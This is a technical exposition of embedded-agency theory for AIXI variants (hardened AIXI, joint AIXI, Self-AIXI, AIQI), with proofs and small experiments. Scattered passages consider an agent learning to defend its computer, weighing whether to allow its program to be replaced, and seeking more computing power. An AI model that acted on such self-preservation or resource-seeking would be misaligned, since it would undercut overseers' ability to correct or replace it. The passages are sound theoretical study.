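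Many hypotheses in the class are probabilistic and can model whatever they can't compute as chance. Suppose AIXI watches a second AIXI sort parcels to the left or right. No program reproduces the second machine's policy exactly. One hypothesis models each choice as a coin flip. Another takes ten more bits to write down and assigns a probability of 0.9 to a heavy parcel going left and to a light one going right. If the machine follows that rule nine times in ten, the longer hypothesis gains about half a bit per parcel on average, so it catches up with the coin flip after about 19 parcels, and AIXI then has a usable model of a machine like itself.

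AIXI's own body is easier to model than the second machine because every hypothesis receives AIXI's choices as inputs. Wyeth suggests that an approximation of AIXI might discover that the computer controlling its arm also approximates AIXI and pursues the same reward signal. This shared goal would give it a reason to defend that computer.

One reader of Bensinger's dialogue imagined an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places, all sharing their data. Whenever it lost a machine, it would find that it could no longer see or act there. Such an agent could learn what losing a machine means while it still had others.

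The guarantee concerns total surprise, so a model can satisfy it and still be badly wrong at one decisive moment. It also covers only the percepts that follow AIXI's actions, not whether the action that occurs will be the one AIXI chose.

### Hardware that produces the wrong action

The MIRI researcher Nate Soares devised a game to test whether an agent understands that it runs on hardware. A box holds ten prizes. The agent may take one, or it may crack the box and take all ten, which requires a very long calculation. But the box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Soares argued that AIXI could not represent the possibility that thinking for longer would heat it up.

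In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) finds this example weak. If an approximation of AIXI controls which calculations run on its hardware, it will learn their effects, including the heat, just as it learns the effects of its other actions. If it doesn't control them, it can still learn to predict the heat from similar situations.

Wyeth prefers a version in which overheating makes the hardware take actions that the agent did not intend. He argues that AIXI really would fail to learn this, because it plans its decisions instead of predicting them. Samuel Alexander, who works on the theory of reinforcement learning, suggested a simpler case to him. A robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

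Some numbers make the failure easier to see. An irradiated room has two buttons. The right button pays 1 and the wrong one pays 0, but half the time the radiation swaps the robot's choice for the other button. A safe room next door always pays 0.8, and the radiation doesn't affect the choice between rooms. Here are four visits to the irradiated room:

| Visit | Button the agent chose | Button the robot pressed | Reward |
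|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | 1 |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| 4 | Right | Right | 1 |

Ordinary AIXI's history records the buttons that were pressed, not the ones it chose, so it learns from the last two columns that the right button has always given a reward of 1 and the wrong button has always given 0. It expects a reward of 1 from going back and pressing the right button, which is more than the 0.8 it expects from the safe room, so it goes back. Over a hundred visits it receives a total reward of about 50, whereas the safe room would have given it 80.

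AIXI correctly believes that the right button always gives a reward, and it perfectly predicts what follows from pressing each button. The error is in the planning formula, which assumes that the robot will press whichever button is best. No percept can correct this assumption, because the mixture assigns no probabilities to actions.

### Two definitions of what AIXI does off-policy

Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether experience could correct this kind of error. When surgeons stimulate a person's brain with electrodes, the person's behaviour changes, and people infer from this that thinking is physical. Wyeth and Hutter discussed whether AIXI could make the same discovery if engineers tampered with its computer. Wyeth reports that they eventually found they had been using slightly different definitions of AIXI.

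The difference concerns off-policy histories, which contain an action that AIXI would never choose. One way to define AIXI is as the policy with the highest expected reward from the first cycle onwards. This determines what AIXI does on every history that its own choices can produce. Off-policy histories contribute nothing to the expected reward of a policy that avoids them, so a theorist has to add a rule for what AIXI does there.

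Under the usual rule, used in the planning formula given earlier, AIXI takes the recorded actions as given, updates its beliefs on the history, and then acts as well as it can from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. The friend's mistakes reveal nothing about the rules of the game. If electrodes made AIXI act badly, it would treat its own bad actions in the same way.

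The alternative rule ignores the recorded actions and works out what AIXI would have done. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, AIXI's policy $\pi^*$ is a function that gives one action for each history, so the agent can reconstruct its past choices from its percepts alone. It computes its first choice $a^*_1$ from the empty history, its second from $a^*_1$ and the first percept, and so on:

$$a^*_t = \pi^*(a^*_1 e_1\, a^*_2 e_2 \dots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1}).$$

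In cycle $t$ the agent chooses $a^*_t$, regardless of the recorded actions. Wyeth credits this variant to Hutter and himself and now calls it hardened AIXI, after the radiation hardening of electronics. Recomputing its past actions slows the agent by a factor of roughly $t$. The near-optimal version is still limit-computable, because the guess for the first action eventually settles, then the guess for the second can settle, and so on through the history.

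After the four visits, hardened AIXI has a different history from ordinary AIXI. It has chosen the right button four times and received 1, 0, 0 and 1. With more visits like these, it comes to expect about 0.5 from the irradiated room and stays in the safe one.

The agent may not need many visits. Suppose it starts with only two hypotheses: the right button always pays (weight 0.9), or the room pays half the time regardless of the choice (weight 0.1). It expects a reward of 0.95 from the first visit, so it goes in. The first reward of 0 rules out the favoured hypothesis. If the room does pay half the time, this takes two visits on average, and the chance that it takes more than ten is about one in a thousand.

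Hardened AIXI can also exploit a predictable fault. If the radiation swapped the buttons 90% of the time, choosing the wrong button would give an average reward of 0.9. Once it had learned this, hardened AIXI would go into the irradiated room and choose the wrong button.

Hardened AIXI discards the record of its performed actions but keeps its percepts, which can show what it did. If a camera shows the robot's finger on a button, for example, hardened AIXI can see that it chose one button and its finger pressed the other. Wyeth thinks that people may be similar. They remember seeing and feeling what they did, and may reconstruct the decision behind it only when they think back. He doesn't regard this as a rigorous argument.

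### The theorem about action corruption

Wyeth's theorem covers any fault that can alter the agent's chosen action before it reaches the world. Let $a_t$ be the chosen action and $b_t$ the performed one. A corruption function $f(b_t \mid b_{<t}, a_t, e_{<t})$ gives the probability of each performed action, given the chosen action and all earlier performed actions and percepts. In the irradiated room, $f$ gives each button a probability of 1/2. Elsewhere, the performed action is always the chosen one.

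An outside observer sees only the performed actions. To that observer, an agent with policy $\pi$ follows the corrupted policy

$$(f\circ\pi)(b_t \mid b_{<t}, e_{<t}) = \sum_{a_t} f(b_t \mid b_{<t}, a_t, e_{<t})\;\pi(a_t \mid b_{<t}, e_{<t}).$$

One can also count the corruption as part of the world. The true environment $\mu$ and the function $f$ together form a larger environment $\mu_f$, which receives the agent's choices, corrupts them and passes the results to $\mu$:

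$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{b_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,b_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t} f(b_i \mid b_{<i}, a_i, e_{<i}).$$

In Wyeth's version of the game, someone in another room has hacked into the controller and sometimes changes the player's moves. To the player, the interference is part of how the game behaves.

The theorem states that hardened AIXI in $\mu$, with its actions corrupted by $f$, receives every sequence of percepts with the same probability as ordinary AIXI playing in $\mu_f$ without corruption. Rewards are part of the percepts, so the two earn the same:

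$$V^{\,f\circ\pi^{\text{hard}}}_{\mu} = V^{\,\pi^*}_{\mu_f}.$$

The proof is short:

1. Take one sequence of percepts and one sequence of performed actions. The probability that both occur is $\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,b_{1:t})$ multiplied by the corrupted policy's probability for each performed action.
2. Each of those probabilities is a sum over the actions that the agent might have chosen. Hardened AIXI's choice depends only on the percepts, so just one term of each sum remains, the one with $a_i = a^*_i$.
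3. Add up the results over all sequences of performed actions. This gives exactly the definition of $\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a^*_{1:t})$.
4. Ordinary AIXI in $\mu_f$ chooses the same actions $a^*_1$ to $a^*_t$ when it receives these percepts, so this is also the probability that it receives them.

The second step fails for ordinary AIXI because its choices also depend on the performed actions. Different sequences of performed actions can lead to different choices after the same percepts, so there is no single sequence of choices to put into $\mu_f$.

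If $\mu$ and $f$ are both computable, so is $\mu_f$, and AIXI's class contains it. AIXI can therefore learn about the corruption with the usual on-policy guarantee. The physics that explains the rest of the site may also explain most of what radiation does to a circuit, in which case $f$ adds little to the length of the hypothesis and reduces its prior weight only slightly.

Wyeth reads the theorem as showing that hardened AIXI deals with computable corruption optimally. This is true in the sense that AIXI itself is optimal, which is that it maximises expected reward under its prior. It can still fail to explore, like the impatient agent that never tried lever A. The theorem also holds for any deterministic policy hardened in the same way, including a foolish one, which would earn whatever it would have earned in $\mu_f$. The recomputation turns a problem that AIXI can't represent into one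 that it can, but AIXI still has to solve that problem through its ordinary learning.

The theorem helps with the technician who replaces the agent's program overnight. Let $f$ pass on the agent's choices until the replacement, and afterwards ignore them and produce whatever the new program would do. In $\mu_f$, AIXI's choices have no effect from that night on. This is the closest AIXI's class can come to expressing alteration, but it gives the correct expected reward, which is enough for deciding whether to allow the replacement. However, AIXI has to believe $\mu_f$ before the replacement happens. The evidence up to then equally fits a hypothesis in which its commands are reversed from that night on, and so remain useful. Only the prior or experience with milder tampering can favour one hypothesis over the other.

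### Would the agent conclude that its choices do nothing?

A robot's circuits determine its movements whether or not anyone interferes with them. Hardened AIXI might therefore come to believe that physics moves the robot's arm and that its own choices have no effect. If it did, it would have no reason to prefer one action over another.

Wyeth thinks the evidence would usually favour the opposite belief. As with the subroutine AGENT, a hypothesis that has to predict AIXI's choice from the circuits does worse than one that receives the choice as an input. Suppose the first gives each observed movement probability 0.9 and the second gives it probability 1. After a hundred cycles without interference, the odds have shifted towards the second by a factor of about 38,000. Where radiation or electrodes interfere, the second hypothesis does badly unless it makes an exception for those conditions.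 Hardened AIXI would then treat its choices as effective in roughly the conditions where they are effective.

This part of the case is informal. It assumes that AIXI will find a hypothesis in its mixture that combines both rules and specifies when each applies, and that AIXI computes $a^*_t$ correctly whenever its choice matters.

### Environments that simulate the agent

Experiments with ordinary learning algorithms give some evidence about how much an agent can learn about itself from experience. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, study "extended environments". Unlike an ordinary environment, which responds only to what the agent does, an extended environment can also run a copy of the agent and respond to what it would have done in another situation. They propose measuring an agent's self-reflection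 by its average reward over all suitably well-behaved extended environments, giving simpler ones more weight, as in the Legg-Hutter score.

In one of their examples, a room contains a button a quarter of the time. Pushing it pays 1, and leaving it alone costs 1. When there is no button, the agent's action doesn't matter. The environment simulates the agent in the same situation with a button present, and takes 1 away if the copy would push it or pays 1 if it would not. Always pushing earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn on average, and never pushing earns +0.5. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard algorithms for 100,000 steps each, with five random seeds:

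| Agent | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 |
| DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) | −0.467 |
| A2C | −0.498 |
| PPO | −0.242 |
| Always pushing (calculated) | −0.5 |
| Never pushing (calculated) | +0.5 |

All four did worse than an agent that pushed at random half the time, which would average 0. Three scored close to what an agent that always pushed would score. The reward for pushing comes immediately, while the penalty comes in rooms where nothing the agent does seems to make a difference.

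Alexander and colleagues suggest that an agent could not discover the connection without thinking about its own hypothetical behaviour. That may be too strong for AIXI. "Empty rooms give reward when I have not pushed recent buttons" is a computable hypothesis about the history, so AIXI's hypothesis class contains it. AIXI could test it by not pushing a few buttons, which would earn 2 less reward each time than pushing. If the test supported the hypothesis, AIXI would stop pushing and earn the higher reward, despite having the wrong explanation. Whether it would ever run the test depends on its prior and its discount factor.

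Other extended environments give the agent no experience to learn from. One of them starts by simulating the agent on a history in which it has just taken action $b$. It immediately gives a reward of 1 if the simulated copy would take action $a$ next, and 0 otherwise. Two agents might both always take $a$ in practice but differ after that history, where the first would take $a$ and the second would take $b$. They behave identically in every ordinary environment, but here the first receives 1 and the second receives 0. The reward depends on a history that neither agent will ever experience, and it arrives before either has acted.

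### The reality check

Alexander and colleagues also tested a modification, called a "reality check", that resembles the recomputation in hardened AIXI. The modified agent checks whether it would have taken the actions in its history. If so, it acts as the original agent would. If not, it repeats its first action from then on. The modified agent behaves exactly like the original in every ordinary environment, because its real history always passes the check.

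The modification can help when an environment simulates the agent in situations that could never arise. In another of their examples, the environment gives a reward of 1 if the agent acts as it would have acted had all its past rewards been 0, and a reward of -1 otherwise. A Q-learner's actions depend on its rewards, so it would sooner or later have acted differently if those rewards had all been 0. The simulated copy then finds an action in its history that it would not have taken, and repeats its first action from then on. After that point the environment rewards the first action and punishes every other, which a Q-learner can easily learn.

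For a harder test, they combined this environment with CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Each action now had two parts, one to move the cart and one for the extended environment. If the agent got the second part wrong, it received a penalty of at least 1 for that step instead of the usual reward. They also built a second combination that rewarded the agent for acting as though its learning rate were half its real value. They ran DQN and PPO with and without the reality check for 10,000 episodes in each combination, using ten random seeds. The reality check significantly improved both algorithms in both combinations.

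The programmers added the check, so these results don't show an agent learning about itself from experience. The check helped by making the agent's hypothetical behaviour simple enough for an ordinary learner to exploit. Alexander and colleagues describe the general benefit as an informal conjecture. They note that an environment could instead punish agents for freezing, so the effect on their overall measure depends on which environments count as simple.

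The reality check would also be a poor defence against radiation. The proof that it never freezes in real life assumes that nothing interferes with the agent's actions. In the irradiated room, the first swapped button would add an action the agent hadn't chosen to the history, and the robot would then repeat its first action forever. Hardened AIXI replaces the unchosen action with the one it would have chosen and carries on.

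### What hardened AIXI still cannot conclude

Hardened AIXI can learn that something in the world changes its actions after it chooses them, but not that something in the world makes the choice, because every hypothesis it considers, including $\mu_f$, takes that choice as an input from outside.

Wyeth accepts this, and thinks that experience with harmless tampering could lead hardened AIXI to expect permanent corruption if something crushed its computer, which would be enough reason to protect the computer. But the agent learns about its place in the world only from events that interfere with its performance. Seeing that computers exist might never lead it to suspect that it is part of the world. It also seems unable to reason from the fact that it is one observer among many. Wyeth isn't sure whether either limitation would cause trouble in practice, and he knows of no example in which the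 first would.

The construction also protects only the agent's actions. If radiation damaged the stored percepts, the agent would reconstruct its past choices from a false record, and the theorem would no longer apply.

Upgrades raise a further problem. A real machine could only approximate $a^*_t$, and more computing power would improve the approximation. After an upgrade, the machine might find that its earlier choices differed from the ones it now computes. It might then classify the earlier choices as corrupted and conclude that more computing power reduces corruption, which would give it a reason to seek further upgrades. Wyeth has not been able to prove this, because the approximations might not converge stably.

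## The case for predicting one's own actions: joint AIXI and Self-AIXI

All of hardened AIXI's hypotheses still receive its choices from outside. A more direct proposal is to treat the agent's actions as data, like its percepts, and learn to predict both. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an exposition of AIXI, suggests that further work could treat the actions as random variables with a universal distribution, then condition on them to predict the percepts. Theorists have since developed two versions of this proposal, joint AIXI and Self-AIXI.

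### One mixture over whole histories

Wyeth and Hutter define joint AIXI in their paper on embeddedness failures. Earlier writers usually assumed such an agent would fail, but nobody had proved it.

Joint AIXI's hypotheses are programs that produce an entire history, including the actions, without receiving any input. Each hypothesis $\rho_i$ gives a probability to every history, and the joint mixture averages them:

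$$\rho(h_{1:t}) = \sum_i w_i\,\rho_i(h_{1:t}).$$

This is Solomonoff's method of prediction applied to the agent's complete record. To plan, the agent needs the probability of a percept given an action, which it gets by division:

$$\rho(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \frac{\rho(h_{<t}a_te_t)}{\rho(h_{<t}a_t)}.$$

Joint AIXI plans in the same way as AIXI, but with these predictions in place of the mixture over environments.

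Joint AIXI and AIXI weight hypotheses differently. When joint AIXI predicts the next percept, it gives hypothesis $i$ the weight $w_i\,\rho_i(h_{<t}a_t)/\rho(h_{<t}a_t)$. This weight depends on how well the hypothesis predicted the actions as well as the percepts. In the room with the red and green light, where AIXI could never become more confident that the machine produces its actions, joint AIXI doubles the odds of that hypothesis in every cycle. The argument from form therefore doesn't apply to joint AIXI. The action joint AIXI is considering also affects the weights, which makes it a kind of evidential decision theorist, an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the world.

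However, joint AIXI doesn't use its predictions of its own actions when it plans. Like AIXI, it assumes that it will take the best action at every later step. In the irradiated room example, it could learn that the robot presses the wrong button half the time, but would still go in expecting to press the right one.

### Actions that defeat the joint mixture

Joint AIXI's data include its own actions, which it chooses by maximising reward rather than by sampling from its mixture. The true source of the data may therefore lie outside its hypothesis class, in which case the usual convergence theorem doesn't apply. So Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions and the agent only has to learn to predict the percepts.

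In one simple environment, each percept copies the action, so action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 0 gives a reward of 0. AIXI's mixture learns this whatever the actions are. If the copying environment has a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, the product of the probabilities that the mixture assigns to the correct percepts over all cycles never falls below $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million.

Wyeth and Hutter show that the joint mixture has no such lower limit, because the same product falls to zero for some sequence of actions. For example, if the joint mixture gives the correct percept a probability of 0.9 in some cycles, 132 such cycles are enough to bring the product below one in a million. They conclude that the joint mixture does not dominate AIXI's, meaning that the joint mixture's probabilities can fall below any fixed fraction of AIXI's. They conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not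 dominate the joint one either.

The result comes from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), which studies sequences such as 00 11 11 00 11, where the first bit of each pair is arbitrary and the second repeats it. The pattern is easy to notice, but Solomonoff's theorem does not cover such a sequence if the arbitrary bits are uncomputable. It had been an open question for six years whether his method would still learn to predict the repeated bits.

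Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence on which it doesn't. They relied on the fact that some programs print a few bits and then no more, so the mixture always gives some probability to the sequence ending:

1. Pick a number $n$ and start with an empty string. Run a program that approximates the mixture from below. Whenever the estimate for one way of continuing the string by a bit exceeds $2^{-n}$, add the other bit instead.
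2. Each added bit gives up more than $2^{-n}$ of probability, so the string stops growing after fewer than $2^n$ bits. From then on, each way of continuing it has a probability of at most $2^{-n}$.
3. The string itself is much more probable, because the instruction in step 1 and the number $n$ describe it completely. Ignoring constants, for $n = 40$ the string has a probability of about $2^{-11}$ and its two continuations together have at most $2^{-39}$. The mixture therefore gives the sequence about a one in 270 million chance of continuing.
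4. Join strings of this kind into an infinite sequence, with $n$ growing fast enough that the earlier strings don't spoil the effect. The mixture is now almost certain, again and again, that the sequence is about to end, and it never does.
5. Write every bit twice, first as an action and then as a percept. A program that stopped after a certain bit of the original sequence can be turned into one that stops between the two copies, at a fixed cost in length. So in infinitely many cycles, at least a fixed share of the probability goes to the history ending after the action and before the percept.

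In the proof, the probability that the joint mixture assigns to the wrong bit shrinks to zero, and Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability of the correct bit stays above a positive constant. The remaining probability is that no percept arrives. If one interprets this as a chance of death, then in infinitely many cycles an agent with this history would overestimate its risk of dying.

### What normalization repairs

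The problem is the probability of an ending. Dividing the probability of each possible next symbol by the total of these probabilities removes it, because they then add up to 1. Solomonoff used this normalization, but most later researchers left it out for technical convenience, and it had not affected any other known result about prediction.

Normalization does make a difference when a computable rule predicts only some symbols of a sequence but is right whenever it makes a prediction. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalized mixture's probability for those symbols converges to 1, even if the rest of the sequence has no pattern. They had in mind tasks such as handwriting recognition, where a fairly simple rule may connect each image with its label although nothing simple generates the images.

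The proof compares the programs that continue the sequence with the wrong symbol to those that continue it correctly. If a program prints a wrong symbol, we can detect this by running the rule alongside it, and cut off the output at the first error. The program then describes exactly that string, with a definite end. Changing the string's last symbol adds only a fixed number of bits to the description, so descriptions of the wrong string have about the same total weight as descriptions of the right one. But Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky proved that, as any sequence grows, descriptions with a definite end become a vanishing share of all the programs that print the sequence so far. The weight of the wrong symbol therefore becomes negligible compared with that of the right one.

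Wyeth and Hutter apply this to agents. In a deterministic environment, the normalized joint mixture learns to predict percepts for every sequence of actions, including those an adversary would choose.

This guarantee is weaker than AIXI's in two ways. Unlike the bound on AIXI's total prediction loss, it doesn't limit how long the learning takes. It also doesn't cover environments that involve chance, such as the two levers in the first example. Wyeth and Hutter think the theorem probably can't be extended to such environments, but the question is open.

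They also describe another mixture that avoids the negative result without normalization. It turns each joint hypothesis into an environment by discarding its action probabilities, then averages these environments. This mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and the joint one. However, a hypothesis in it gains weight only by predicting percepts. In the room with the light, the machine hypothesis and its rival would again keep the same relative weight, except within hypotheses that are themselves joint mixtures.

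### Whether joint AIXI would choose such actions

The adversary's sequence is highly contrived. The adversary checks the mixture's estimates and always does something they assign low probability, whereas joint AIXI chooses its actions for reward. In the copying environment, the best policy is to choose 1 in every cycle. If joint AIXI did this, its whole history would be computable, and Solomonoff's ordinary theorem would guarantee that it learned to predict the percepts.

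But nobody has shown that joint AIXI settles on this policy, or that it learns to act well in reasonable environments generally. Its choices don't come from any of its own hypotheses, so the standard proofs don't apply. Wyeth and Hutter think these difficulties justify Hutter's original choice of a mixture over environments. Meulemans and colleagues keep the single mixture over whole histories, but let the programs in it consult an oracle.

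### Self-AIXI's two mixtures

Catt and colleagues wanted a more efficient alternative to AIXI's planning. AIXI searches through possible futures in every cycle and then discards the results. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero also search, but they train a neural network to predict the moves that the search recommends, so the next search has a better starting point. Self-AIXI goes further by learning to predict its own actions and searching only one step ahead.

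It keeps AIXI's mixture over environments, $\xi$, and adds a second mixture, $\zeta$ (the Greek letter zeta), over a class $\mathcal{P}$ of policies that it might be following. Each policy $\pi$ has a weight $\omega(\pi)$, and the agent predicts its next action by averaging:

$$\zeta(a_t \mid h_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi\in\mathcal{P}} \omega(\pi \mid h_{<t})\;\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t}).$$

After each action, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, just as AIXI updates the weights of environments after each percept:

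$$\omega(\pi \mid h_{1:t}) = \omega(\pi \mid h_{<t})\;\frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})}{\zeta(a_t \mid h_{<t})}.$$

It then chooses the action

$$\pi_S(h_{<t}) = \arg\max_a\; Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a)$ is the discounted reward it expects if it takes $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts.

Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms every morning. The steady room gives a reward of 0.6 whatever the agent does. The lever room has a good lever that gives a reward of 1 and a bad one that gives 0, and the agent knows which is which. The agent thinks it might have a careful policy, which always pulls the good lever, or a careless one, which pulls either lever with equal probability. If it gives these policies weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it expects to pull the good lever with probability 0.65. Its expected reward in the lever room is therefore 0.65, so it chooses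 that room.

Once inside the lever room, the agent compares the two levers and pulls the good one, acting a little better than it predicted. It then updates its prediction of its own behavior, raising the weight of the careful policy to 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.46. The next morning, it values the lever room at about 0.73.

This also helps in the irradiated room. Self-AIXI learns from the recorded actions, so it comes to expect the robot to press the right button only about half the time, and it stays in the safe room. Unlike hardened AIXI, it doesn't need to recompute its past choices.

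Wyeth and Hutter point out that Self-AIXI is less general than joint AIXI because it gives independent prior weights to policies and environments. In the room with the light, Self-AIXI can learn that it pulls lever A on red and lever B on green. It can also learn from its percepts that a machine in the corner is wired with the same rule. But it has no hypothesis in which the machine explains Self-AIXI's behaviour, because no fact about the environment can change a policy's weight.

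### Why Self-AIXI should approach AIXI

Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually expects as much reward from its own policy as AIXI's planning could obtain. All quantities below are averages over the histories Self-AIXI might produce.

First, the agent learns to predict itself if its policy $\pi_S$ is in $\mathcal{P}$ with positive weight. This follows from the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, with the roles of policy and environment exchanged. On the histories the agent produces, the total variation distance between the future it predicts and the one its real policy would produce converges to zero.

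Next, this limits how much the agent can gain by improving a single action. Write $V^{\zeta}_{\xi}$ for the value of behaving as $\zeta$ predicts and $V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}$ for the value of the agent's real policy, both according to its beliefs about the environment. Improving one action gains no more than improving all of them, and two policies can't differ in value by more than the distance $D$ between the futures they produce:

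$$0 \;\le\; \max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a) - V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h) \;\le\; V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h) - V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h) \;\le\; D(\xi^{\pi_S},\xi^{\zeta}\mid h).$$

Since $D$ shrinks to zero, so does the gain from improving one action.

The third step is to show that a policy is close to optimal if no single change improves it by much. This isn't true in general, because the agent could be wrong about how well it would behave somewhere it never goes. Catt and colleagues therefore add a condition that they call being "sensible off-policy". Call the difference between the best possible value and the value of the predicted behaviour the shortfall. On average, the shortfall after the worst alternative action must be at most $1+\alpha$ times the shortfall after the action the agent takes, for some $\alpha$ with $1+\alpha < 1/\gamma$. If the gain from improving one action stays below $\beta$, the shortfall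 is then less than

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.001$, this is about 0.018. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the shortfall does too.

Finally, the result has to hold in the true environment $\mu$, not just on average over the mixture. The mixture gives every history at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability, so the average shortfall in the true environment is at most $1/w(\mu)$ times the average under the mixture, and therefore also goes to zero.

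This theorem compares the two policies using the agent's beliefs. For Self-AIXI to earn as much reward as AIXI in reality, its beliefs must also become accurate about the consequences of AIXI's actions, which Self-AIXI may never try.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof assumes that Self-AIXI's policy belongs to its own policy class $\mathcal{P}$. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the class of all computable policies, it excludes Self-AIXI's policy, which depends on two mixtures that no program can compute exactly. Adding the missing policy may not help, because this would change $\zeta$ and might change the agent's choices, so the added policy would no longer be the agent's own. Catt and colleagues left the search for a suitable class to future work. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* supplies one using reflective oracles.

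The same paper also questions Catt and colleagues' formula for $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}$. The formula averages over policies using their weights from before the action, although taking the action would change those weights. Suppose the careful policy has a weight of 0.1 and enters the lever room on 90% of mornings, while the careless policy has a weight of 0.9 and enters on 10%. With the old weights, the lever room is worth 0.55, so the agent chooses the steady room. But if the agent counts entering the lever room as evidence about its policy, the two policies become equally likely, the lever room is worth 0.75, and it chooses that room. Which calculation is right depends on whether an agent should treat an action it is only considering as evidence about its policy.

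Catt and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that Self-AIXI is sensible off-policy except with some exotic hypothesis classes. The two-room example suggests that the exceptions need not be very exotic. Suppose again that the careful policy has a weight of 0.1 and the careless one 0.9, but that both always choose the steady room. The agent values the lever room at 0.55, so it goes to the steady room every morning and never finds out how it would behave at the levers. It earns 0.6 a day forever, while AIXI would earn 1.

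In this example, the agent's policy is in its class. The agent always chooses the steady room and would pull the good lever if it entered the lever room, just as the careful policy does. Only the off-policy condition fails. If choosing a room and acting inside it take one cycle each and $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortfall after entering the lever room is about 1.26 times the shortfall after entering the steady room, and the condition requires this ratio to be less than 1.11. A universal class with a simplicity prior might rule out cases like this one, but nobody has proved that it does.

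### Replacing the assumption with random actions

Kim and Lee avoid the off-policy condition by making the agent explore. In each cycle, their version of Self-AIXI takes a random action with a small probability $\tau$ and otherwise follows the usual rule.

In the example, this agent would sometimes enter the lever room by chance and almost always pull the good lever there. If the policies in its class allow for such random choices, two visits are enough to raise its estimate of the lever room from 0.55 to about 0.65. After that, it would choose the lever room deliberately.

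The proof works because random choices give every short detour a minimum probability. With two actions and $\tau = 0.01$, each action always has a probability of at least 0.005, so any detour of two actions has a probability of at least 0.000025. The agent's predictions converge on-policy, and its policy now includes these detours. Once the total prediction error is much smaller than 0.000025, the agent can't be badly wrong about what follows such a detour. Longer detours are less probable, but discounting makes what happens after a very long one unimportant.

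Kim and Lee conclude that the agent's value in the true environment eventually stays within a small tolerance of the best possible value. They still assume that the agent's policy class contains its policy and its environment class contains the true environment. The agent also has to keep taking random actions forever, so its value only comes close to the best.

### Experiments with a self-model

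Catt and colleagues also tested whether a program that can actually run benefits from modeling its own actions. They started with MC-AIXI, an existing approximation of AIXI. It learns about the environment by context tree weighting, which predicts the next symbol by averaging over many ways of using the most recent symbols. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates an action's value by simulating many possible futures.

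The original program chooses actions at random in the later part of each simulation. The modified program, MC-Self-AIXI, instead uses a second context tree to predict its own actions. The two programs are otherwise the same. Each ran once for 10,000 steps in each of five small environments, with 500 simulations per step. The table gives their average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps.

| Environment | MC-AIXI | MC-Self-AIXI |
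|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

Catt and colleagues report no significant difference in the first two environments and a clear advantage for the self-model in the other three. With only one run per environment, the size of the advantage is uncertain. They note that MC-AIXI can perform optimally with more data and computing time, so the self-model seems to speed up learning rather than raise the best performance the agent can reach.

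The experiment showed that predicting its own behaviour can make an agent's search more useful, because the simulated futures then resemble those the agent is likely to produce. It didn't test Self-AIXI's rule of looking only one step ahead, since both programs search many steps ahead.

### Self-AIXI and empowerment

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), by Hayashi and Takahashi, gives the self-model a different interpretation. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence what it observes later. It is high when the agent can bring about many distinguishable futures, so an agent locked in a cell has little.

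Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to Self-AIXI's objective, weighted by $\lambda$, that pushes the self-model $\zeta$ toward the optimal policy $\pi^*$. The term is based on $\ln\left(\pi^*(a \mid h)/\zeta(a \mid h)\right)$, which is zero when the two policies give an action the same probability. Hayashi and Takahashi interpret the extended objective as a form of variational empowerment, in which a learned model approximates quantities that are hard to compute exactly.

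When $\lambda = 0$, the term disappears and the agent is the original Self-AIXI, so the interpretation depends on a term that Catt and colleagues didn't include. The term also refers to the optimal policy, which Self-AIXI was designed to avoid computing by search.

### Predicting the reward without predicting the actions

Kim and Lee mainly study another agent, AIQI ("Universal AI with Q-Induction"). It has no model of the environment and no separate model of its policy. For each available action, it predicts the return, the total discounted reward over the next $H$ cycles. It then takes the action with the highest predicted return, though it occasionally chooses at random.

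The return on an action is known only after $H$ cycles. AIQI therefore rotates through several predictors. Each one records a return once every $N$ cycles, where $N$ is at least $H$, so the returns it learns from are always complete by its next turn.

The return depends on what the agent does during those $H$ cycles, so an accurate prediction must account for its later actions. But unlike Self-AIXI, AIQI doesn't predict those actions separately. It predicts how much reward will follow if it pulls a given lever now, without assigning probabilities to which lever it will pull next.

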